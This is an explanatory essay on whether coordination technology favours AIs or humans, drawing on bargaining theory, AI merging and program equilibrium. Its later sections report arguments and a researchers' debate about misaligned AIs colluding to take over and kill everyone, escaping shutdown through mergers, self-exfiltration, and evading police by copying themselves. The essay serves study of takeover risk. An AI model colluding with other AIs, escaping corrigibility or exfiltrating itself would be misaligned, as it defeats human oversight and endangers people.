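# Will better coordination technology favour AIs over humans?

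## What coordination technology is, and what it would mean for it to favour one side

Coordination technology is any tool or mechanism that makes it easier for two or more parties to find a joint course of action, agree on it, monitor it or enforce it. Contracts and courts are old examples, and AI systems that negotiate or audit on someone's behalf are new ones. Humans can use such tools among themselves, AIs may come to do the same, and humans and AIs may use them with each other. Writers on AI disagree about who would gain most, partly because "favour" can mean several different things.

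A bargaining failure occurs when parties miss an agreement that all of them would have preferred to what happens instead. Suppose two AI companies keep racing even though each would accept a six-month pause in development if the other paused too. *LLMs as trusted mediators*, an essay on using large language models as go-betweens, gives reasons why neither company proposes the pause. A company that admits it could accept one reveals its true position, which its rival can exploit. Neither company can tell whether the other's agreement would be genuine. And if the talks collapse, each has still learned something about the other's strategy, so even trying to agree is risky.

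### Choosing the terms and making them stick

If the companies do start talking, they have to settle how long the pause lasts, which systems it covers and who inspects whom. Then each has to keep its word while the other might be cheating. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every problem of cooperation between states has this structure. He objected that states must agree on terms before there is anything to enforce, whereas scholars at the time were mainly debating cheating and states' worries over who gains more. In his model, states first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt. They then play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each side does better in any single round by cheating, although both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating.

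The tasks of reaching an agreement and enforcing it affect each other. Each side has more reason to hold out for better terms in a treaty that will bind for fifty years than in one that nobody expects to last. So a tool that improves enforcement does not automatically make agreement easier to reach.

### Why a deal exists, in numbers

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out the bargaining model that most of this debate uses. In the model, fighting is costly. For example, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.7, and fighting costs A 10 and B 15.

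A's expected result from a fight is 70 less 10, which is 60. B's is 30 less 15, which is 15. A therefore prefers any split that gives it more than 60, and B prefers any split that leaves it more than 15. Both do better than fighting if A gets between 60 and 85. In Fearon's notation, with the prize scaled to 1, this range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are each side's costs of fighting. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, which is 25 in this example.

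The result requires only that there is some true probability that A would win, that neither side likes gambling so much that it prefers the fight for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon grants that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but finds this the weakest of the possible explanations, because parties can usually add money to the deal, link the dispute to another one, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

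The "fight" could be a war, but it could also be a trial, a strike or a price war. Fearon notes an exact parallel to war in the economics of law, where the puzzle is why litigants pay for a trial when they could settle.

### Why rational parties still miss it

Fearon finds two main reasons why anyone would fight even if a better deal always exists. Neither relies on stupidity or on leaders who escape the harm of fighting.

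One is private information, meaning something a party knows about its strength, costs or aims and has reason to misstate. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while B thinks its own chance is 0.5. A now wants at least 70 and B at least 35. Those demands add up to 105, so no split of 100 can meet them.

A and B can still end up fighting when they agree about the odds. Suppose A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 15 or only 5. B will concede up to 85 if its costs are high, but only up to 75 if they are low. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, asking for 75 is safe, while asking for 85 gets more if B's costs are high and starts a fight if they are low. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's costs are high, demanding 85 is worth 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80, where 60 is A's expected payoff from fighting. This is more than the safe 75, so A demands 85 and accepts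 a 20% chance of a fight that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

B can't convince A that its costs are low just by saying so, because a high-cost B would say the same, and A knows it. Fearon shows that in this kind of game a costless announcement changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. One of his cases is the outbreak of the Russo-Japanese War in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

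The other answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The same can happen to A and B if A wins with probability 0.85 when it strikes first and 0.55 when B does. A will now keep the peace only if it gets at least 75, and B only if A gets at most 70. No split satisfies both conditions, although any split that gives A between 60 and 85 is still better for both than an open fight at the original odds. The deal fails even though neither side deceives or misunderstands the other. An expected shift in relative power can have a similar effect.

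In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AIs whose goals conflict with ours, and expects both obstacles to be worse than they are between states. AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and an AI and a human may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Capabilities may also increase suddenly, which makes today's promises hard to rely on. Goldstein restricts the argument to AIs of roughly human-level power. The restriction matters because the model is of little use when one side is far stronger. If A is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, the lower end of the range is 100, and A has no reason to settle for less than everything.

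### Who gets what

The bargaining range in the original example leaves 25 to divide, and nothing so far determines who gets it. Each party's outcome depends on its disagreement point and its bargaining power, which are easy to confuse. The disagreement point is what a party gets if there is no agreement, which is 60 for A and 15 for B. Bargaining power is whatever determines how the gains from a deal are split once the disagreement points are fixed, such as patience or the ability to commit first.

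The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard answer for parties with equal bargaining power. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. He then laid down conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet: it should leave no agreement on the table that both would like better, it should treat the two alike when their situations are alike, and it should not change merely because some unchosen options disappear. Only one outcome meets them all, the agreement that maximises

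(u<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>A</sub>) × (u<sub>B</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>),

where the u's are what each side gets from the deal and the d's are their disagreement points. For A and B this means making (x − 60)(85 − x) as large as possible, where x is A's portion. The answer is 72.5 for A and 27.5 for B. Each gains 12.5 over fighting, in line with Nash's observation that bargainers who can pay each other in money end up with equal money profits. (Nash's own paper covers only parties who cannot affect each other's welfare without consent, so treating a fight as the disagreement point stretches it a little.)

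Equal skill is a strong assumption, and it would not hold if one side were a very good negotiator. A gets 85 if it can make a single final demand, but only 60 if B can make one instead. A side that loses less from delay can wait for the other to give way. If A can visibly commit to refusing anything under 80, B will accept 20, because a fight is worth only 15 to it.

Changes in the disagreement point work differently. If A finds a way to fight at no cost, its fallback rises from 60 to 70, and the Nash split moves to 77.5 for A even though no fighting occurs. A gains because it has less to fear from failed negotiations, although it is no better at bargaining.

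### What counts as coordination technology

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series from the research organisation Forethought on tools that near-term AI could make possible, uses "coordination tech" to mean tools that make it faster and easier for groups to stay in step, resolve disagreements, identify coalitions or negotiate deals that benefit everyone. It puts arbitration and confidential verification in a separate group, "assurance and privacy". This report considers the two groups together when asking who gains, because both make possible deals that would otherwise fail, and a negotiator is of little use to parties who cannot trust what they sign. The term here covers contracts, courts and treaties, as well as AI negotiators, AI arbitrators, and confidential auditors that can check a sensitive fact and report only the answer.

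The gunslinger version of the example shows what enforcement does. There, A would keep the peace only with 75 or more, and B only if A had 70 or less, so no deal was possible. If a court can impose a fine of 10 on whoever strikes first, A will settle for 65 and B will let A have up to 80. Any deal in that range gives both sides reason to keep the peace, so no one has to pay the fine.

A confidential auditor addresses the problem of private information. In the earlier case, A does not know whether fighting would cost B 15 or 5. If the auditor certifies the true figure, A demands 85 from a high-cost B and 75 from a low-cost B, and the fights stop. A's expected result rises from 80 to 83, but B's stays the same, because a high-cost B still gets 15 and a low-cost B gets 25, which is what it would have expected from fighting. The whole saving goes to A because A makes the final demands. If the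 two had bargained as equals in Nash's model, they would have shared it.

### Three senses of "favour"

"Favour" can refer to absolute gains, to shares, or to the power to combine, and a technology can favour one side in one of these senses and the other side in another. So although it would be natural to say that the auditor favours A, the claim is ambiguous.

In absolute terms, a technology favours A if A's position improves by more than B's. Suppose a new tool lets A and B stop fighting and settle on 78 for A and 22 for B. A gains 18 over its expected result from fighting and B gains 7, so the tool favours A.

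The same settlement favours B if we measure each side's share of the total. Before the tool, the fight destroyed 25 of the 100, and A could expect 60 of the remaining 75, or 80%. After the deal, A has 78%. Someone who wants humans to live well will look first at absolute gains, but someone who worries about who will control the future has more reason to look at shares, because relative power may decide later disputes.

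Absolute gains are also hard to measure. In one of Nash's examples, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his. We can't tell from this who gained more, because the scales have no common unit, and multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten would not change the predicted deal. Claims that AIs or humans would gain more therefore need a shared measure, such as money, energy or computing power. Even then, an AI and a human may want very different things from the same resource.

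The third sense is about one side's ability to combine against the other. Suppose A is a group of separate agents that have never fully acted together. A new tool lets them do so, which raises their chance of winning a fight from 0.7 to 0.85. A's fallback is now 75 and B's is 0. If the two sides then reach the Nash bargaining solution with equal bargaining power, A gets 87.5 and B gets 12.5. They avoid a fight and waste nothing, but B gets less than the 15 it could have expected from fighting before the tool arrived, because the tool had strengthened A before the bargaining began.

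People who fear coordination among AIs worry most about this possibility. Goldstein sketches how it might develop, starting with small joint actions such as strikes at companies that employ AI workers. AIs might then pool resources through digital currencies, agree on common aims through online polls, and arrange to protect one another. Goldstein does not think they would need their own government to become a threat, since guerrilla forces manage with much looser organisation. Humans can also benefit from acting as a bloc, because it gives them a better fallback than they would have if an opponent could pick them off one at a time.

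### Whose goals, and which pairings

All of this depends on who A and B are, and "AI" can mean two kinds of party. Some AIs may have goals of their own. The worrying case is misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. Other AIs are delegates, which negotiate or act for a particular person or group. If a delegate does this faithfully, whatever it wins belongs to that person or group. So when two companies' delegates agree on a supply contract, it makes sense to classify the deal as coordination between humans, even though AIs negotiated it.

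Bargaining can fail even when the delegates are loyal. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that aligning each AI system is not enough to prevent catastrophic bargaining failure between them. That fits Fearon's model, in which the parties' loyalties play no part. Two loyal delegates can still bluff or be unable to trust each other. A delegate might also be only partly loyal, serving its client while pursuing some aim of its own. A single negotiation would then belong partly to one category and partly to another.

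Sorting parties by whose goals they pursue gives three kinds of coordination to compare. AI–AI coordination is among AIs with goals of their own, AI–human coordination is between such AIs and people, and human–human coordination is among people, whether or not they act through delegates. A technology may make all three easier, and whether it favours one side then depends on how easy each is afterwards compared with the others.

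Even a tool that treats every pairing alike can change who deals with whom. An AI might have two offers. A joint project with other AIs is worth 10 to it but would cost 6 to arrange and police, for a net gain of 4. A contract with a human firm is worth 8 and costs 3, for a net gain of 5, so the AI chooses the firm. If the tool halves all coordination costs, the project nets 7 and the contract 6.5, so the AI chooses the project instead. But humans can use the tool too. If it lets several firms make a joint offer worth 9, at the same halved cost of 1.5, the AI nets 7.5 and stays with the humans.

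## The case that AIs will coordinate with each other more cheaply than humans can

The computer engineer Wei Dai posted an early version of this argument, *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), to a mailing list in July 2008. It begins with two companies that could both gain from working together. If they stay separate and trade, they have to pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that owners suffer when managers and employees pursue their own goals.

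Dai thought that AIs would find merging far more attractive than companies do. Two AIs could create a third, design it to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and physical assets. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.) The new AI would have no private goals that anyone had to police. Its makers would need to check its goals only once, during construction, and Dai expected this to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

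Some invented figures show why a one-off check matters. Suppose two parties spend 4 a year on contracts with each other. If they are human firms and merge, they save 3 a year but lose 3 a year to agency costs, so they gain nothing. If they are AIs and merge, they also save 3 a year, but they pay 8 once to inspect their successor. Their savings exceed the inspection cost before the end of the third year and continue for as long as the successor lasts.

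Dai suggested that, if the analysis was right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals could come close to this by all adopting the same combined goal while a trusted third party checks that they do. That process might stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left to check the last agreement. Dai's 2019 *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* makes the broader claim that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans now can. Merging is its main example, but running many copies of one system or reading each other's code might also make coordination easier for AIs.

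### Adding two goals together

An AI that values only paperclips and an AI that values only staples might each own half of each of two factories. The first factory can make 10 tonnes of paperclips or 4 tonnes of staples a day, and the second can make 4 tonnes of paperclips or 10 tonnes of staples. If each AI runs its own half of each factory, the paperclip AI gets 5 + 2 = 7 tonnes of paperclips a day and the staple AI gets 7 tonnes of staples.

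Now suppose they merge into an AI that maximises

w × clips + (1 − w) × staples,

where w is the weight on clips. With w = 0.5, the first factory's daily output is worth 5 as clips and 2 as staples, so the merged AI makes clips there and, by the same reasoning, staples at the second factory. The result is 10 tonnes of each, which is better for both original goals. With w = 0.8, clips from the second factory are worth 3.2 and staples only 2, so both factories switch to clips. That yields 14 tonnes of clips and no staples, and the staple AI would never agree to it. Any weight between 2/7 and 5/7 gives 10 and 10.

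The two AIs could also reach 10 and 10 by swapping half of one factory for half of the other. The advantage of merging is that they don't have to make sure that each hands over its half and never takes it back.

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes cases in which a weighted average fails. In one, an AI that wants clips and an AI that wants staples each get 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes their favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. Suppose a merged AI would have a 90% chance of reaching the clip target and an 88% chance of reaching the staple target. With equal weights, it would put everything into clips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge.

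Tossing a coin to choose between the two goals would give the clip AI a 45% chance of success and the staple AI a 44% chance, and both might well prefer that to a war. But the merged AI would value the coin toss at 0.89 and pursuing clips at 0.90, so if it follows standard decision theory, it will not toss the coin. One fix is for the two AIs to toss the coin before they build the merged AI and then give all the weight to the winner's goal, but they would need some way to stop the loser from backing out.

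In Dai's other example, the two AIs have different beliefs. They find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Both value the contents at 3 and a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, which is more than the 2 it gets from keeping the dollar. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance, so it expects only 1.35 from an attempt and leaves the safe shut. Again, the AIs would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that AIs might agree to merge only into something that standard decision theory counts as irrational. Mergers like these would also be harder to negotiate, since AIs with all-or-nothing goals or different beliefs have to agree on much more than one weight.

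### Building a successor together

Once two AIs have agreed on a design for a successor, they could build it at a site both can watch, check it against the design, transfer their resources to it and shut down. The danger is that one AI could keep its resources while the other hands everything over. They can guard against this without a court by designing the successor to pursue the compromise only after both have transferred their resources. If only one does, the successor acts purely for that AI. Whoever transfers first then risks little, and an AI that holds back loses the benefits of the compromise.

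An AI could use the same method to prove what code it is running. Other AIs may have no way to tell whether the code it shows them is the code that controls it. But they can watch it build a new version of itself from that code and then transfer its resources to the new version.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably lead to human extinction, also suggest that AIs might leave humans out of their deals. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds for honesty. If that proved hard, AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that they both trust. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans could not take part in such a project even if invited, because they would probably lack the skill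 to propose a trustworthy mind design or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. They grant that some minds may be good enough to reject every dishonest proposal, but think it extremely unlikely that human minds are among them.

That claim is easiest to accept when the gap in ability is very large. People rely on bridges and medicines they couldn't design because they trust experts to check them, and an AI that people already trusted could do the checking here. But people would first need an AI that they were right to trust, and if they could reliably build one, they would already have solved much of the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. People also can't rebuild themselves under observation to prove that they mean to keep their side of the bargain.

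### AIs that people can switch off

Merging may also be harder for AIs that remain under human control. Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they let people shut them down or change how they work, and that any successors they build do too. Dai pointed out in a 2019 post that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way.

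Suppose a company's corrigible AI and an uncontrolled AI plan a joint successor. No design satisfies both the company and the uncontrolled AI. If the company can switch the successor off, the uncontrolled AI's goals depend on people who don't share them. If it can't, the company's own AI has used the merger to escape being switched off. Dai infers that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. Otherwise, coordination technology will favour uncontrolled AIs over both humans and the AIs that work for them.

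How much this matters depends on what merging adds to other forms of cooperation. A corrigible AI can still sign contracts, and its owners can approve the large ones. Two companies could even merge their AIs if they first agreed on who would hold the off switch, though reaching that agreement would be an ordinary bargaining problem between people. But a corrigible AI can't make a promise that still holds if its owners change their minds. If it offers to leave a disputed resource alone for fifty years, the other party has to trust the owners too.

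### Many copies of one system

A second post by Dai from 2019, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, describes a way for AIs to coordinate that requires neither a merger nor a utility function. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most of the mental work that people can.) In many industries, large firms have an advantage because they can spread their fixed costs over more sales, and because monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost. But companies eventually stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Ten people form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or mistrust each other, and a hundred form 4,950.

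If copies of one AGI did all of a company's work, and every copy were loyal to the chief executive, the company would avoid nearly all the internal costs that come from people wanting different things. It would not have to watch for shirking, and departments would have no reason to hide information from each other. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* makes this argument and suggests that some countries might put all their productive resources under a single AGI to outcompete the rest. The first step towards this does not require much planning. *AGIs as collectives* observes that anyone who has trained one AGI will have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn.

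Copying is probably the least speculative way for AIs to coordinate easily, since copying software is already routine. But in this example the copies are delegates of the chief executive or the country's leaders, so the technology favours the copies' owners over everyone else. It favours AIs only if the copies share goals of their own.

Copying also doesn't guarantee shared goals. Two copies share a goal if both want the world to contain more paperclips, but they are rivals if each wants to make the most paperclips itself, even though their code is identical. Even a group that agrees on its aims can duplicate work or act on outdated information, as human teams do.

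### Programs that read each other's code

AIs with different goals could also stay separate and make their cooperation depend on what they read in each other's code. Game theorists have worked out this case in detail, usually starting from a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

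*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a computer program instead of a move. Each program can read the others' text before choosing its player's move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, where no player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

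If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the original program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so cooperation is stable even without a court or a second round in which to retaliate.

However, the texts have to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by the mathematician Andrew Critch, notes that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect against it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, describes two designers who write the same rule in a different order. One writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate",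 so their programs defect against each other. The method works if the designers can talk beforehand and agree on one text, but that already requires coordination.

#### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that reason about an opponent's behaviour instead of comparing texts. In the simplest version, a program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, so none can exploit it.

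The outcome is less obvious when two such programs meet, because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, resolves this. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each program could use it to establish that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. A formal system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So a proof of P exists, both programs' searches succeed, and they cooperate.

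A real computer can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the approach to programs that check only proofs up to a certain length. Two such programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this theory into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also settled an open question about what happens when the program meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. The original program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 5 and the more trusting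 program gets 0. Two copies of the trusting program also do badly. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, with the moves swapped, each finds a proof that the other defects, so both defect and get 1.

#### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's move. But if two such programs meet, neither finishes, because each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

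When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations continues until one program cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both players always cooperate and get 3 each. The chain contains (1 − e)/e simulations on average, which is 9 if e is 0.1 and 99 if e is 0.01.

Now suppose one player submits a program that always defects. Its opponent cooperates with probability e and otherwise copies the defection. The defector expects

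5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e,

or 1.4 if e is 0.1. It would have got 3 by cooperating, so constant defection loses whenever e is below one half. The other player pays a small price for trying to cooperate, because it gets 0.9 instead of the 1 it would get by simply defecting.

However, an e below one half isn't always low enough, because a program can defect just some of the time. If it defects with probability q, it expects

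3 + (3e − 1)q − (1 − e)q².

When q is small, the last term hardly matters, so a program gains by defecting occasionally if e is above one third. If e is 0.4, a constant defector gets only 2.6, but a program that defects one time in ten gets about 3.01. Cooperation is stable against every program only if e is one third or less. This limit depends on the payoffs, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) gives two thirds for a milder dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

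Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, whereas a simulating program only has to run it. Oesterheld also shows that the proof-based program and the simulating program cooperate with each other, while the exact-copy program cooperates with neither. This compatibility matters for AIs from different developers, who may never have agreed on a method.

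Simulation is harder with more than two players. A program that simulates each of two opponents with probability 1 − e starts 1.8 new simulations on average if e is 0.1. Each of those starts 1.8 more on average, and the process may never end. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this problem but can leave the program unable to tell whom to punish, since an opponent may be defecting only in response to someone else's defection. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many further rounds each one simulates. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulating programs can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can. AIs might therefore need some common infrastructure before they could cooperate in large groups this way.

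#### Who can use these results

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, says that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. This supports Dai's conclusion, but the models don't require the players to be AIs. Tennenholtz's players are programmers who use software to act for them. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld imagines a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to donate to other charities, and points out that governments are partly transparent too, because others can read their constitutions and laws. Language models can now write such programs for their users. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submitted Python programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. Coordination between humans could therefore become easier in the same way, as long as people are willing to let readable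 programs decide for them.

Cooperation also depends on how much a program can learn about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues considered players who can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes. The stable outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, which for a Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. In their experiments with partly transparent programs, more transparency led to more cooperation. The theorems therefore show what AIs could achieve if they could read each other well, but not whether real neural networks can be read that well.

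### AIs without a written goal

The most common objection to the merging argument is that today's AIs are neural networks, and nobody can identify a utility function inside one. If they have none, it makes little sense to propose averaging two AIs' utility functions. Some sceptics add that an AI reading another AI's code would be like a person trying to judge someone's honesty from a brain scan.

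Defenders reply that two AIs could merge without having their goals written down as formulas. It would be enough to isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, then train a successor to do well by a weighted average of the two evaluations. In some networks that part may be too entangled with the rest to separate. AIs whose goals can be separated would then have an advantage, they argue, because only they could merge. Designers can also explore a far wider range of minds than biological evolution did, and they have good reason to look for minds that coordinate well.

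Competition doesn't always reward cooperation, though. An agent does best when it enjoys the benefits and leaves the work to others, which is one reason cooperation is fragile in nature. AIs may even find it easier to cheat than people do, because an AI that breaks a contract might escape the police by copying itself to another country and carrying on under a new name. Competition would therefore favour AIs that cooperate only with partners they can check, but sceptics doubt that AIs can do this checking.

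### Agreeing on the split

Even perfect enforcement can't set the weights in a successor AI. That takes bargaining.

Program equilibrium has the same gap. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it to, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Full cooperation is one such outcome, but so is one player always cooperating while the other cooperates 60% of the time. On average, the first then gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. This is also stable, because if the first player changes its program, the second player's program always defects and the first player gets at most 1.

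Each player wants to be the one that gets 3.8. If each submits an exact-copy program that reserves the better role for the player submitting it, the texts don't match and both programs defect. Both players then get 1, the worst result for the pair, even though they can read each other's code perfectly. The simulating program avoids this failure only because its design already fixes an equal split.

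Defenders of the merging argument accept that it is about enforcement, but they think enforcement is the larger problem for humans. Big companies, for example, lose a great deal to shirking and office politics, which dividing the profits differently would not fix. Critics point to wars, and to couples who can't agree on who does the dishes, as failures of bargaining. AIs might also be better at bargaining. If they could show each other their goals and their chances in a fight, they could apply a formal rule such as Nash's bargaining solution, and they would be less likely to fight because they disagreed about who would win. However, an AI in a weak position would have reason to hide its weakness.

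Fearon's point that parties hold out for better terms in a lasting deal applies even more strongly to mergers, which may be permanent. If a merger is permanent, an AI that accepts a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.4 cannot negotiate a better one later.

### Gradual growth

Matthew Barnett, a writer and researcher on AI forecasting, accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans do, but he rejects the assumption that this ability arrives all at once or follows automatically from intelligence. Current AIs can't merge, and he expects the ability to coordinate to increase in small steps and to differ from one AI to another. Power would then concentrate gradually, so people would notice the harm before it became extreme and could pull back if it looked too great. He also expects humans to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans.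 If so, people would never have to deal with a perfectly united AI coalition while they are still in charge.

One answer is that small steps can still lead to AIs that act as a single agent. Barnett doesn't deny this, but he expects people to have time to respond. To use that time, they would have to act together, and rival AI companies may fail to do so for the same reasons they fail to agree on a pause.

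A steady improvement can also have a sudden effect. In the figures at the start of this section, a merger saved two AIs 3 a year, which is worth 30 if they plan ten years ahead. They stay separate while the cost of inspecting a successor falls from 100 to 31, so an observer sees no change, but they merge when it reaches 29. If many AIs faced the same costs, they would all merge at about the same time. That is less likely if AIs differ in this ability, as Barnett expects, because some pairs would merge well before others and give people a warning.

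## The case that humans can offer AIs better deals than other AIs can

Easy coordination among AIs threatens people only if the AIs want to coordinate against them. Any one AI could make a deal with people instead. In July 2025, several researchers debated which partner an AI would choose, in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). In that post, Daniel Kokotajlo reposted and replied to a critique of *AI 2027*, the scenario of which he is lead author. In the scenario, misaligned AIs win the trust of companies and governments, take over the world and then kill everyone. The critique, by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that people could use other AIs to defend themselves.

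Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that other AIs would help humans. They might all be misaligned, which would give them the motive and the means to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. A commenter called GideonF was less sure, arguing that if three such AIs planned to split the reachable universe equally, humans could offer one of them 80% instead of a third to help defeat the other two. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked more generally why the AIs would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans.

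### Why an AI might prefer people

Davidson argued that an AI can talk to people at least as easily as to other AIs, so communication gives other AIs no advantage as partners. People can also make their offers openly, while AIs that are plotting together have to hide theirs.

People can back their offers with courts and other legal institutions that they already want to preserve. AIs that plan to seize power can't do this, and each knows the others are willing to lie and break the law. Davidson compared these AIs to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other once they have undermined the rule of law, and pointed to countries where coups recur.

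A plot is also easy to betray. If just one AI faction sides with people, it can report all the others.

Finally, some AIs may have diminishing returns to resources, meaning that they value each extra unit less than the last, as most people value a second house less than their first. People would not need to offer such an AI a large part of the universe to satisfy it.

Davidson concluded that humans probably have the advantage in making deals, even with a superintelligent AI, but was quite uncertain. AIs might have ways to bind themselves that people don't know about or would refuse to use, such as the mergers Dai described.

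### Why people might still lose the bidding

Finnveden supports offering deals to AIs but doesn't expect such deals to prevent a takeover reliably. The simplest reason is that people may never make the offer. Even if credibly promising AIs a large share of all future resources would avert a takeover, Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that people would do it. People could do many things to reduce the risk, and Finnveden doubts that they will do most of them. AIs might also bungle their deals with each other, but developers will keep making AIs smarter until they no longer do.

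Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at making deals and that people might not. But a few people with money could make an offer without the agreement of all humanity.

Finnveden answered that a few people can't bind a government. They would struggle to give an AI legal rights that later governments would be unlikely to reverse, or weapons that would let it punish a broken promise. But "a big bitcoin wallet" might be enough for an AI with strongly diminishing returns.

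AIs plotting a takeover don't have to rely on each other's word either. Finnveden expects them to make sure that each keeps some bargaining power afterward. For example, three AIs might each keep a third of the world's robots and factories, so that cheating any one of them would hurt the cheater. Davidson replied that humans can also share power with an AI this way, and that they have courts too, but granted that AIs may be more willing to share power.

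People might also be unable to judge which AI is telling the truth when two AIs accuse each other of plotting. Researchers have proposed letting AIs debate such claims in front of a human judge. Finnveden expects this to fail once AIs are capable enough, because the judge may not have access to the relevant facts and a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in a very long argument.

Davidson thought that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company's computers. Plotters could choose only plans too complicated for an informer to explain, but that would rule out many of their options. A true report could still fail to change anything. Elsewhere in the thread, Kokotajlo imagined employees who conclude that their company's AI is dangerous but can't convince enough colleagues to act.

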